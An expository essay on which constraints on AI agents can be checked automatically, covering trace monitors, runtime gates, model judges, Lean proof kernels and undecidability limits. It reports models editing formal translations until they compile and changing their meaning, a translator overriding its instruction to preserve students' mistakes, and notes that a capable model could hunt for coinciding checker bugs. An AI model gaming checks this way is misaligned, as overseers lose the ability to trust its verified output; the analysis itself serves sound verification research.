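# Constraints on AI behaviour and which of them can be verified automatically

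## The constraints and the kinds of check

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a mail client or a bank's payment interface. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes the model as a reasoning engine that chooses and orders tool calls. Many of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so the people who deploy agents place constraints on them. A program can check some of these constraints. Others need a person or a model to interpret a rule, and for a few, no amount of observation can settle whether the agent complies.

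Most checks work on a trace, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their results, and any recorded reasoning steps from one run. A trace may lack information that a check needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, recommends recording the name of each tool that an agent uses. Developers must opt in to recording the call's arguments and results, because these may contain sensitive information. With the default settings, a trace would show that an agent made a payment but not whom it paid or how much, so a check on spending limits could not run on it.

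### One assistant, five constraints

Consider an assistant in a company's accounts department that reads invoices, sends email and makes payments. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops a theory of runtime guardrails using a simpler example, an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user. The daily cap and the revocation rule in the table follow Ray's. Suppose the company sets the daily cap at $10,000 per recipient and requires a manager's approval for any single payment above $5,000.

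| Constraint | Definition | Rule for the invoice assistant | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | Each conclusion follows from the facts and steps before it. | The line items add up to the total. | A step |
| Safety | The agent does not take actions that cause serious harm. | No recipient gets more than $10,000 a day, and nothing goes out after the user revokes access. | A trace |
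| Policy compliance | The agent follows the written rules of the organisation it acts for. | Payments above $5,000 have prior approval, and disclosures to suppliers are "adequate". | A trace, including the text of what the agent sends |
| Robustness | Changes to the input that should not matter leave the agent's behaviour the same. | A reworded invoice gets the same decision. | A set of runs |
| Calibration | The agent's stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. | Of the invoices that it is "95% sure" are genuine, 95% are genuine. | A population of predictions |

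The assistant can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. It might read one line item as $50 too high, drop $50 from another, and still arrive at the correct total. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer after an invalid reasoning trace as a failure, and count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This scoring suits an agent that will process thousands of invoices, because errors that cancel out on one invoice may not do so on others.

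Safety and policy compliance overlap. The approval rule exists partly to prevent harm, and a company could write the daily cap into its payment policy. They differ mostly in where the rules come from, and policies also contain many requirements that have little to do with harm. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a method for checking a model's reasoning as the model produces it, divides policy rules into those on the process and those on the output. For the invoice assistant, the requirement for prior approval is a rule on the process, and the requirement for adequate disclosure is a rule on the output.

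*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses different categories. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, which it defines as a limit on how bad the consequences are when the agent fails. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. The same objection applies to any single score that combines the five constraints in the table.

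### Steps, traces, sets of runs and populations

How much a checker has to examine depends on what the constraint applies to. It can catch a wrong sum by checking the step where it occurs, but it may have to look across several steps to catch a breach of the daily cap. If the assistant pays one supplier $4,000 three times in a day, each payment is below both the approval threshold and the cap, but the $12,000 total exceeds the cap.

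Checking robustness takes at least two runs. If the assistant pays an invoice in one run and rejects a reworded copy in another, either decision could be reasonable by itself, but the inconsistency is a fault. Checking calibration takes many more cases. If the assistant says it is 95% sure that each of 200 invoices is genuine, about ten should turn out not to be, so one forged invoice among them doesn't show that the assistant is poorly calibrated.

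Computer scientists have formal terms for some of these differences. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a *safety property* if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set. "Send nothing after revocation" is a safety property because once the assistant has sent the forbidden email, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

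A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, every finite sequence *α* has some continuation *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*. "Every invoice eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. An assistant that has ignored an invoice for a year could still answer it tomorrow, so no finite trace refutes the requirement. But "Every invoice gets an answer within 30 days" is a safety property, because a finite trace that shows an invoice still unanswered on day 31 refutes it.

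Many ordinary rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a company may require that a disputed invoice stay unpaid until a manager decides the dispute, and that the manager eventually decide it. The first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

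The formal term "safety property" is easy to confuse with safety in the everyday sense. "Never use capital letters in a subject line" is a safety property, although nobody would come to harm if the assistant broke it. "Eventually warn the bank about a stolen password" is a liveness property, even though it is important for preventing harm. The approval rule, listed under policy compliance in the table, is also formally a safety property. The literature on agents uses the term even more loosely. Dantas and colleagues, for example, apply it to any formula in temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order of events) that describes a plan's actions.

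Neither term covers a requirement that compares runs. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a property of a whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. Their standard example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Suppose the assistant can see the company's bank balance and must not let it influence emails to suppliers. No single email proves a leak, so a checker would have to compare runs that differ only in the balance and see whether the emails differ too.

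*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) places robustness in the same class. For the invoice assistant, the requirement would be that for all runs *r* and *r′*, if the two invoices have the same content, then the two decisions are the same. This version is strict because language models usually have some randomness in their output, so the assistant might give different decisions on two identical copies of an invoice. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure consistency across identical runs separately from robustness to changed inputs.

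Calibration is also a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a limit on the mean response time over all executions, under which one slow response is acceptable only if the others were fast enough. Similarly, whether one mistake is acceptable at a stated confidence of 95% depends on the rest of the record. In practice, checking calibration requires different tools from those for bans and duties. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a limit on the rate of false positives cannot be expressed in a temporal logic that handles only true and false statements. A checker for calibration needs a language that can count and average.

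### What a pass establishes

Five kinds of check appear in work on agents, and a "pass" means something different in each.

A *proof* establishes that a specification holds in every case it covers. A specification is a constraint written precisely enough for a machine to check. For example, an engineer could prove that the code which releases payments never lets a recipient's daily total exceed $10,000, whatever sequence of payments the assistant requests. The proof would still depend on assumptions about everything outside that code, such as that the clock is accurate and that there is no other route to the bank. According to *SoK*, however, it is currently impractical to prove things in advance about a whole system that contains a large language model.

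*Runtime enforcement* uses a gate, a program that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. A pass establishes that this action, added to what the agent has already done, does not break the rule. It does not show what the agent will propose next, but the gate will check that proposal too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical rule: an irreversible action on any object requires prior approval for that same object. A monitor can check a trace against the same rule and report violations without blocking anything.

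*Testing* means running the agent on chosen cases. A pass proves only that the agent behaved correctly on those cases. A failure is much more informative, because a single reworded invoice that gets a different decision refutes the strict version of robustness.

*Statistical estimation* supports claims about unexamined cases, but only about rates. If the assistant handles 300 randomly drawn invoices without an error, its error rate on such invoices is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This result does not identify which invoices the assistant will get wrong. It also holds only for the population sampled, so it may not carry over to invoices from a new supplier or to forged ones.

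The remaining kind of check is *judgement*, in which a judge (a model or a person) decides by interpretation whether a condition holds, for instance whether a disclosure is "adequate". A pass establishes that the judge thought the condition held. The value of a pass depends on two error rates, which Ray defines as the miss rate (the share of real violations that the judge lets through) and the false-alarm rate (the share of compliant cases that the judge flags). Attaching a judge to a gate does not remove these errors. If a gate blocks emails when a model assesses their disclosures as inadequate, it will let through any inadequate disclosure the model misses.

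### Sound, complete, decidable

A check is *sound* if it never passes behaviour that breaks the constraint, and *complete* if it passes all behaviour that satisfies it. For the approval rule, a gate that blocks all payments above $5,000 is sound but incomplete, because it also blocks approved payments. A gate that accepts any approval in the trace is complete but unsound, because approval for one supplier's invoice would let through a payment on another supplier's invoice.

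Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Meyer observes in *Soundness and Completeness* that a bank can stop all card fraud by rejecting every transaction. Meyer also stresses that both terms depend on a prior decision about what counts as a violation. A check that rejects a legitimate purchase is incomplete if the goal is to prevent fraud, but unsound if the goal is for a card with enough credit to work. Usage also varies between fields. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that "sound" typically means catching all bugs in analyses that examine a program without running it, but warning only of true bugs in analyses of running programs.

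Meyer considers soundness more important in principle than completeness, since a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. In practice, though, people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, and an accounts department would probably switch off a check that held up half of its legitimate payments. Dantas and colleagues found no approach to checking agents that is sound, complete and scalable, captures the meaning of the rules, and leaves the agent useful.

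In computability theory, a question is *decidable* if some program always stops and answers it correctly in every case. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that works on a puzzle and takes a forbidden action only if it finds a solution. Suppose the assistant writes such a program, and the forbidden action is a payment after revocation. The rule is precise, but no method can tell for every program of this type whether the payment will ever happen, because such a method would also determine whether an arbitrary computation ever stops, which is known to be impossible. Correct answers about particular programs are still possible, and Meyer points out that existing tools give them for very large classes of programs.

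A rule is *procedurally checkable* if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts, with no interpretation. Such a procedure can check whether an email contains the approved disclosure paragraph, but not whether the disclosure is adequate, because the facts in the trace do not determine what "adequate" means. This is a problem of interpretation rather than computation, so adequacy is not "undecidable" in the technical sense, and a judge can always reach a verdict on a short email in a few seconds. Precise rules can also be hard to check. Checking whether a finished trace contains a payment after revocation is a simple lookup, but whether a program could ever make such a payment can be undecidable.

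### Four questions for each constraint

Four questions help determine how far a machine can verify a constraint: what evidence would show that it was violated, what evidence would show that it was satisfied, when that evidence exists, and who wrote the specification.

Refuting a claim and confirming it often take different amounts of evidence. If an assistant is supposed to send no email after its permission to do so is revoked, one late email shows that it broke the rule, but a year of compliance does not confirm that it will comply the next day. For an invoice total, the same calculation can either expose an error or confirm that the total is correct.

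A check can prevent a violation only if the facts it needs are available before the action. Otherwise it can only record the violation afterwards. The facts needed for the daily cap exist before the payment leaves, so a gate can enforce the cap. A fake invoice may not come to light until weeks later, when the real supplier complains, and by then the evidence is useful only for measuring calibration. Evidence can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that engineers must retest the affected parts whenever the model, a tool or a policy changes.

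The author of the specification matters because a check can only compare behaviour with what someone wrote down. The finance department can state the cap as a number, which leaves little room for error in copying it. For "adequate" disclosure, a lawyer or regulator may have written the rule and an engineer the formal version, and the two can differ in meaning. The assistant could pass every check and still break the rule the lawyer had in mind. For robustness, the author is, less obviously, the tester who decides that two differently worded invoices have the same content.

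## Logical validity: checking proofs and reasoning steps

Computers can check logical validity more rigorously than any of the other constraints, because logic and arithmetic have exact rules. But these checks need reasoning in a formal language, and agents mostly reason in English, so someone has to translate it first. If the translation is wrong, passing the check may not show that the agent's original argument is valid.

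### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them. Much of the recent AI work in mathematics uses one called Lean. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if *A* and *B* are both true, then *B* and *A* are both true. The part after it is the *proof term*. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". Here `h` is a proof of "*A* and *B*". Its parts `h.right` and `h.left` are the proofs of *B* and *A*, and the angle brackets combine them in that order.

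Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks whether the proof is correct. It works out the type of each piece of the term and then compares the type of the whole with the statement. If the two pieces were swapped, the term would contain a proof of *A* where a proof of *B* belongs, and the kernel would reject it.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use *tactics*, commands that build the terms for them. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves a similar theorem with a single tactic, `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. Other tactics leave most of the computation to the kernel. In an example from *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, the proof term for 2 + 2 = 4 is very short, and the kernel does the sum when it checks the term. The kernel could check the total on an invoice in the same way.

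Lean's kernel checks only the finished term, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model wrote it. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes the part that turns a user's text into terms as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A language model can therefore guess at proofs freely, since the kernel should reject the bad guesses.

A reader also needs to know what a proof assumes. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does when it introduces the theorem that 2 = 2. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a proof assumes, including any `sorry`. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, counts a proof as complete only if this list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without such a rule, a user could add the theorem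 itself as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom.

Once the kernel accepts this proof, the statement holds for every possible *A* and *B*. A failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is false, because the proof may just be hard to find. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and gives feedback on each step. In a linear algebra course, the system marked 40 of 1,020 correct and faithfully translated steps as wrong, often because its automatic prover could not find a proof.

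### Checking everyday reasoning

Lean requires far more detail than people normally write, so some researchers use simpler formal languages. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a language model make one short claim at a time in a fixed format, such as `DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat`. A constraint propagator, a simple kind of solver, checks each claim before the model continues. They aim to catch mistakes like one they found in an ordinary written chain of reasoning, where the model concluded that Adam was the engineer but listed him as the teacher in its final answer.

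Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each. The propagator keeps a grid of the pets each person could still have, which at first allows all three for everyone. When the model outputs "Alice has the cat", the propagator removes the cat from Bob's and Carol's cells. If the model next outputs "Bob has the dog", only the fish is left for Carol, and the propagator fills that in without input from the model. The propagator would reject a later claim that Carol has the cat, report that it contradicts the grid, and let the model try again.

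This procedure checks that the claims are consistent with one another, which is weaker than checking that they are valid. If the only clue about pets is that Alice does not have the dog, she could have the cat or the fish, yet the propagator would accept the claim that she has the cat. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that it can accept a fabricated claim that fits the earlier ones.

In a test of the method, Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted 35 logic puzzles from a public benchmark. It solved none when it answered directly or reasoned in ordinary prose, 28 with the propagator, and 34 when the propagator also gave hints about which cell to work on next. The zeros may be unreliable, because the sample includes puzzles with only two houses, and because in a separate test the scoring program wrongly gave a larger model 0% when it could not read that model's longer answers.

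A further experiment tested checking and hints separately on six puzzles, with three runs of each. The model succeeded in every run with hints alone and in 72% of runs with checking alone. When it failed, it had usually got stuck rather than contradicted itself, so the checker had few errors to catch on these puzzles. Most of the improvement came from the hints, which told the model where to look.

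Many arguments do not fit into a grid. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates reasoning into a small programming language with separate kinds of step for calculations, assumptions, deductions and conclusions. A program runs the calculations and compares the results with what the model wrote. It also checks that no step relies on a later one and that the reasoning respects any constraint written as code, such as "the robot's position is never (2, 3)". A second model judges the rest. For the invoice assistant, a program could add up the line items, but a model would have to judge whether "Acme Ltd" on the invoice is the same company as "Acme Limited" in the contract.

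If a check fails, the system reports where the error is, and the first model tries up to five times to repair its reasoning. The table gives the results for the strongest of the three models tested, a version of Qwen3. Chain-of-Verification is an earlier method in which a model writes questions to check its own draft.

| Task | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (30 problems) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
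| Planning a robot's route (300 tasks) | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Working out family relationships from stories | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

VeryTrace's gain over Chain-of-Verification is large for route planning, where a program can check most of the constraints, but disappears for family relationships, where nearly everything goes to the second model. In mathematics, VeryTrace solves two more problems out of 30 than no checking. These figures measure only final answers, not how often a step that passes is valid. A pass from VeryTrace is only as reliable as its weakest part, which is usually the judge.

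### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel can't check *faithfulness*, which is whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates the problem with the extreme value theorem, "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. The paper gives three possible translations of the theorem, and all of them compile, meaning that Lean accepts them as well-formed statements.

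| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *K* is compact and nonempty, and *f* is continuous on *K* | There is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | True, and the intended theorem |
| B | *K* is compact, and *f* is continuous on *K* | Same as A | False |
| C | Same as A | For every *y* in *K* there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | True, but trivial |

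Version B fails for the empty set. The empty set is compact, and every function on it is continuous because there are no points where continuity could fail. Version B would therefore imply that the empty set contains a point *x*. The word "nonempty" rules out this case. The English sentence omits the word because mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation gives version B. A faithful translator has to add the missing assumption.

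Version C swaps the order of "there is" and "for every". Choosing *x* = *y* for each *y* proves it, since *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*y*). Its conclusion holds even for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no maximum.

People will probably notice the mistake in B, because nobody will manage to prove B. The mistake in C is more dangerous because Lean will accept a one-line proof of C, and a reader who sees only that the proof passed may think it proves the extreme value theorem.

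In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis had changed the meaning. They then deliberately altered statements to test ways of detecting wrong translations. Compiling caught 11% of these, trying to prove the statement caught 41%, and a language model acting as judge caught 63%. Their own method caught 90% and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful translations.

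In this method, a model reads the English theorem and writes *probes*, statements that should follow from the theorem or imply it. Lean then tests whether the formal version has the same relations to the probes. If each probe independently exposes an error with probability α, the chance that *k* probes all miss it is (1 − α)^*k*. For errors in the type of a mathematical object, the measured α was about 0.31, so eight probes should miss only about 5% of them, but the method missed 34%. Some of the difference may come from probes that Lean could not settle within the time limit, but its size suggests that some errors can be exposed by few probes or none. In one case the translator had replaced groups with monoids, a more general structure, and every probe gave the expected result.

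Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean had the highest compilation rate of the eight systems in the main comparison, at 87.2%, but only 57.7% of its translations counted as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 of its translations that compiled but failed the test, and confirmed 54 as real errors by majority.

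One of these errors involved a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, which should therefore contain the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix met the formal assumptions without containing the identity. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes similar conventions in arithmetic. In Lean, division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 for natural numbers. If an engineer used natural numbers for invoices, a $300 credit against a $200 bill would leave a balance of $0, and the company would lose $100 without any error message.

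Feedback from Lean can encourage unfaithful translations. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this feedback but no other tools, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were judged unfaithful also rose, from 9 to 76. The model edited its translations until they compiled, and some of the edits changed the theorem.

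Unfaithful translation is a serious problem for a system that checks someone else's reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that LeanSide had translated 18 of 1,038 correct student steps unfaithfully, or about 2%. For incorrect steps, which the system exists to catch, the figure was 22 of 117, or nearly a fifth. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the resulting product was impossible, so Lean could not compile it. The translator corrected the slip to make the code compile, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's mistakes. Lean therefore checked a step that the student had not written.

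Newer models translate much better. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the textbook statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each. Two stronger models reviewed the 54 rejections and classed only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it assessed some of its own work. But Lean proofs showed, independently of the reviewers, that GPT-5.2 had given different grades to equivalent translations in nine pairs.

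This result follows a simple pattern. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *m* the judge's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

With *m* and *f* both at 10%, the share of the judge's objections that are correct is 79% if 30% of the translations are wrong, but 8% if 1% are wrong. As the translator improves, a larger share of a fixed judge's objections are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues did not have anyone review the translations accepted from the newer models, so the true error rate of those models is unknown.

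### False premises

A valid argument can start from a false premise. Suppose the invoice assistant reasons that the goods arrived, the account number belongs to the supplier, and payment is therefore due. A proof assistant can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't check who owns the account. The argument would be just as valid if the invoice were forged.

LeanSide always marks a student's assumptions in green, because students may assume whatever they like. This rule caused one error in the classroom study, when the system misclassified an incorrect step as the repetition of a known fact and marked it as right without checking it.

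In VeryTrace, one model extracts the facts from the original problem without seeing the reasoning, which makes it harder to invent a fact to justify a bad step. On 150 planning tasks, this separation raised the success rate from 88% to 95%. A judge then compares each assumption in the reasoning with the extracted facts. This can expose a premise that is missing from the source document, but not a falsehood in the document itself.

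Contradictory premises are worse than false ones, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. In an earlier version, one problem contained a condition that nothing could satisfy, so a trivial proof was enough to "solve" it. A machine can sometimes prove that a set of assumptions is contradictory. The team ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they also produced a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample or an impossible assumption. Many of the variants share problems, so these numbers are not error rates.

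### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and passed Lean's kernel. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Since everything follows from `False`, the same method could have "proved" any theorem.

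De Moura traces the error to how the kernel handled certain definitions of new data types. Such a definition can have a parameter that none of the type's data uses. The kernel dropped these parameters before checking them, so an ill-formed expression in one could go unnoticed. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage catches the bad expression. In the false proof, the definition went directly to the kernel and skipped that stage. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program and that the logic behind Lean is unaffected.

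More worryingly, a second checker also passed the false proof. Nanoda is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust. It did check the spot that the official kernel skipped, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that happened to let the hidden expression through. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

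De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. This seems right, but two checkers protect best when their errors are independent, and a capable model searching for a proof that passes both can look for cases where their errors coincide.

The main response, which de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), has been to ship Lean with four additional kernels since October 2026. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all of them. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel with a proof of its consistency. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so a programming mistake in the kernel cannot let a proof of `False` through.

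The consistency proof still relies on set theory being consistent and on the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler, which could have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages to let the same false proof through.

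Failures can also happen in the software around the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the tactic `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that had not gone through the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that under a smooth outside force, the speed of the fluid can become infinite. According to OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, its agents found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean and verify it. The theorem in the Lean file is proved, but people can still dispute how well the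 file corresponds to the proof OpenAI published in prose.

Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. A commenter on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) is more sceptical of formal verification in general, and points out that it shows whether people proved what they wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing.

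The Lean version could differ from the prose in its statement or its proof. If the Lean statement left out a condition on the outside force, for instance, Lean could have certified a different theorem. A difference between the proofs would matter to mathematicians who want to understand the result, and the prose could contain a mistake that the Lean version avoids, but this would not cast doubt on the theorem.

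Mickus and Petkevičius explain that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, a reader has to examine only the main statement and the definitions it uses. The intermediate results can be strange or trivial without making the main statement false, so a sceptic doesn't need to compare two long proofs line by line.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, also defends the value of formal proofs but asks readers to test them first. It uses a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, as a mathematician who knows Lean would see immediately.

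Other statements take much more work to read. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in which about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important definitions. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof of it exists. This argument has some force, because a careless statement of a hard theorem will often be false, like version B of the extreme value theorem, and then no proof will pass. But it doesn't help with a statement like version C, which is wrong and easy to prove. The Navier–Stokes statement should be easier to check than the classification, because it mainly needs derivatives, integrals and smooth functions, which Mathlib already defines.

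The sceptics' concern is reasonable given OpenAI's later work. In October 2026 the company released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena has no particular reason to expect that the remaining files will fail the tests. Still, a paper can come with Lean code without Lean having checked its main theorem. Mickus and Petkevičius found a similar problem in a project on fast multiplication, where five of ten goals were labelled "Proved" but only three of the proofs covered the full claim, while the other two covered special cases.

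One way to avoid such disputes is to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, with the help of a language model. According to *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026), others formalised the counterexample within hours in Lean and in a second proof assistant, Isabelle, using a version of the conjecture registered in advance. This meant nobody could suspect them of adjusting the statement to fit the counterexample.

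Comparator, a tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, supports the same division of labour by keeping the statement and the proposed proof in separate files. The user specifies which axioms the proof may use. A company using an agent could write the statement itself and leave only the proof to the agent. It would still have to express its requirement as a formal statement, which is much harder for a payment policy than for an equation.

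## Safety: which bans and duties finite evidence can settle

A safety rule can ban harm or ban a named event. Someone has to decide what counts as harm to apply "Do nothing that causes serious harm", while the log is enough to check "Make no payment after the user revokes access". A company can approximate a ban on harm by listing banned events, but the list will have gaps. For example, if the invoice assistant pays a well-forged invoice, it harms the company without doing anything on the list.

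Deciding whether something is harmful takes a judge. A machine can check for named events, but only within limits that depend on whether it checks a whole program before the program runs or each action as the agent proposes it.

### Checking a program before it runs

Some agents act by writing short programs. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must back every verdict with a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a fixed procedure can check in finite time. For a program that performs the forbidden action, the certificate can be the number of steps after which the action happens, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps.

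A certificate of safety has to rule out the forbidden action at every future step. This is easy for many programs. For example, a program with no payment instruction will never pay anyone. But any system that certifies every safe program also certifies some unsafe ones.

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether a computation ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it. Suppose a program *D* could. Then someone could write a program that runs *D* on its own code and does the opposite of what *D* predicts. *D* would be wrong about that program, because it loops forever if *D* predicts that it will stop and stops if *D* predicts that it will loop.

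Pérez-Acle's program from earlier can be changed to run any computation *C* instead of the puzzle, and to open a safe, the forbidden action, if *C* ever stops. The program is safe exactly when *C* never stops. If every safe program had a certificate, we could solve the halting problem by running *C* one step at a time and checking the next possible certificate between steps. Eventually either *C* would stop or we would find a certificate showing that it never will. The halting problem can't be solved, so some safe programs must lack certificates. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to argue that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence.

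For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upward and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unresolved, is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but proving that the program never opens the safe would prove the conjecture. The program is hard to verify even though it is only a few lines long and easy to read.

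### Duties and secrets

Pérez-Acle compares the ban with a rule on confidentiality and a duty to respond. For each rule, the table shows whether a sound certificate system can cover every program that breaks it, and whether one can cover every program that follows it.

| Rule | All violations? | All compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
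| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Certificates can't cover every violation of the duty to respond, or every case of compliance, because a late answer looks like a missing one until it arrives. A program that runs *C* whenever a request arrives, and answers only if *C* stops, breaks the rule exactly when *C* never stops, so certificates for all violations would again solve the halting problem. Certificates for all compliant programs would solve it too. Suppose a program runs *C* for *n* steps on request number *n*, goes silent if *C* has stopped by then, and otherwise answers. It keeps the rule exactly when *C* never stops. A long record of prompt answers doesn't prove that this program complies, because it may leave the next request unanswered.

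A leak is easy to prove if the program publishes 0 for one secret and 1 for the other, because comparing the two runs reveals it. Proof is harder when an output never arrives. Suppose the program publishes 0 at once for the first secret, but for the second it runs *C* first and publishes 0 only if *C* stops. If *C* never stops, the outputs differ and the program leaks, but an observer waiting for the second output can't tell whether it is missing or slow. This result assumes that the observer ignores timing, since otherwise the delay itself would be a leak.

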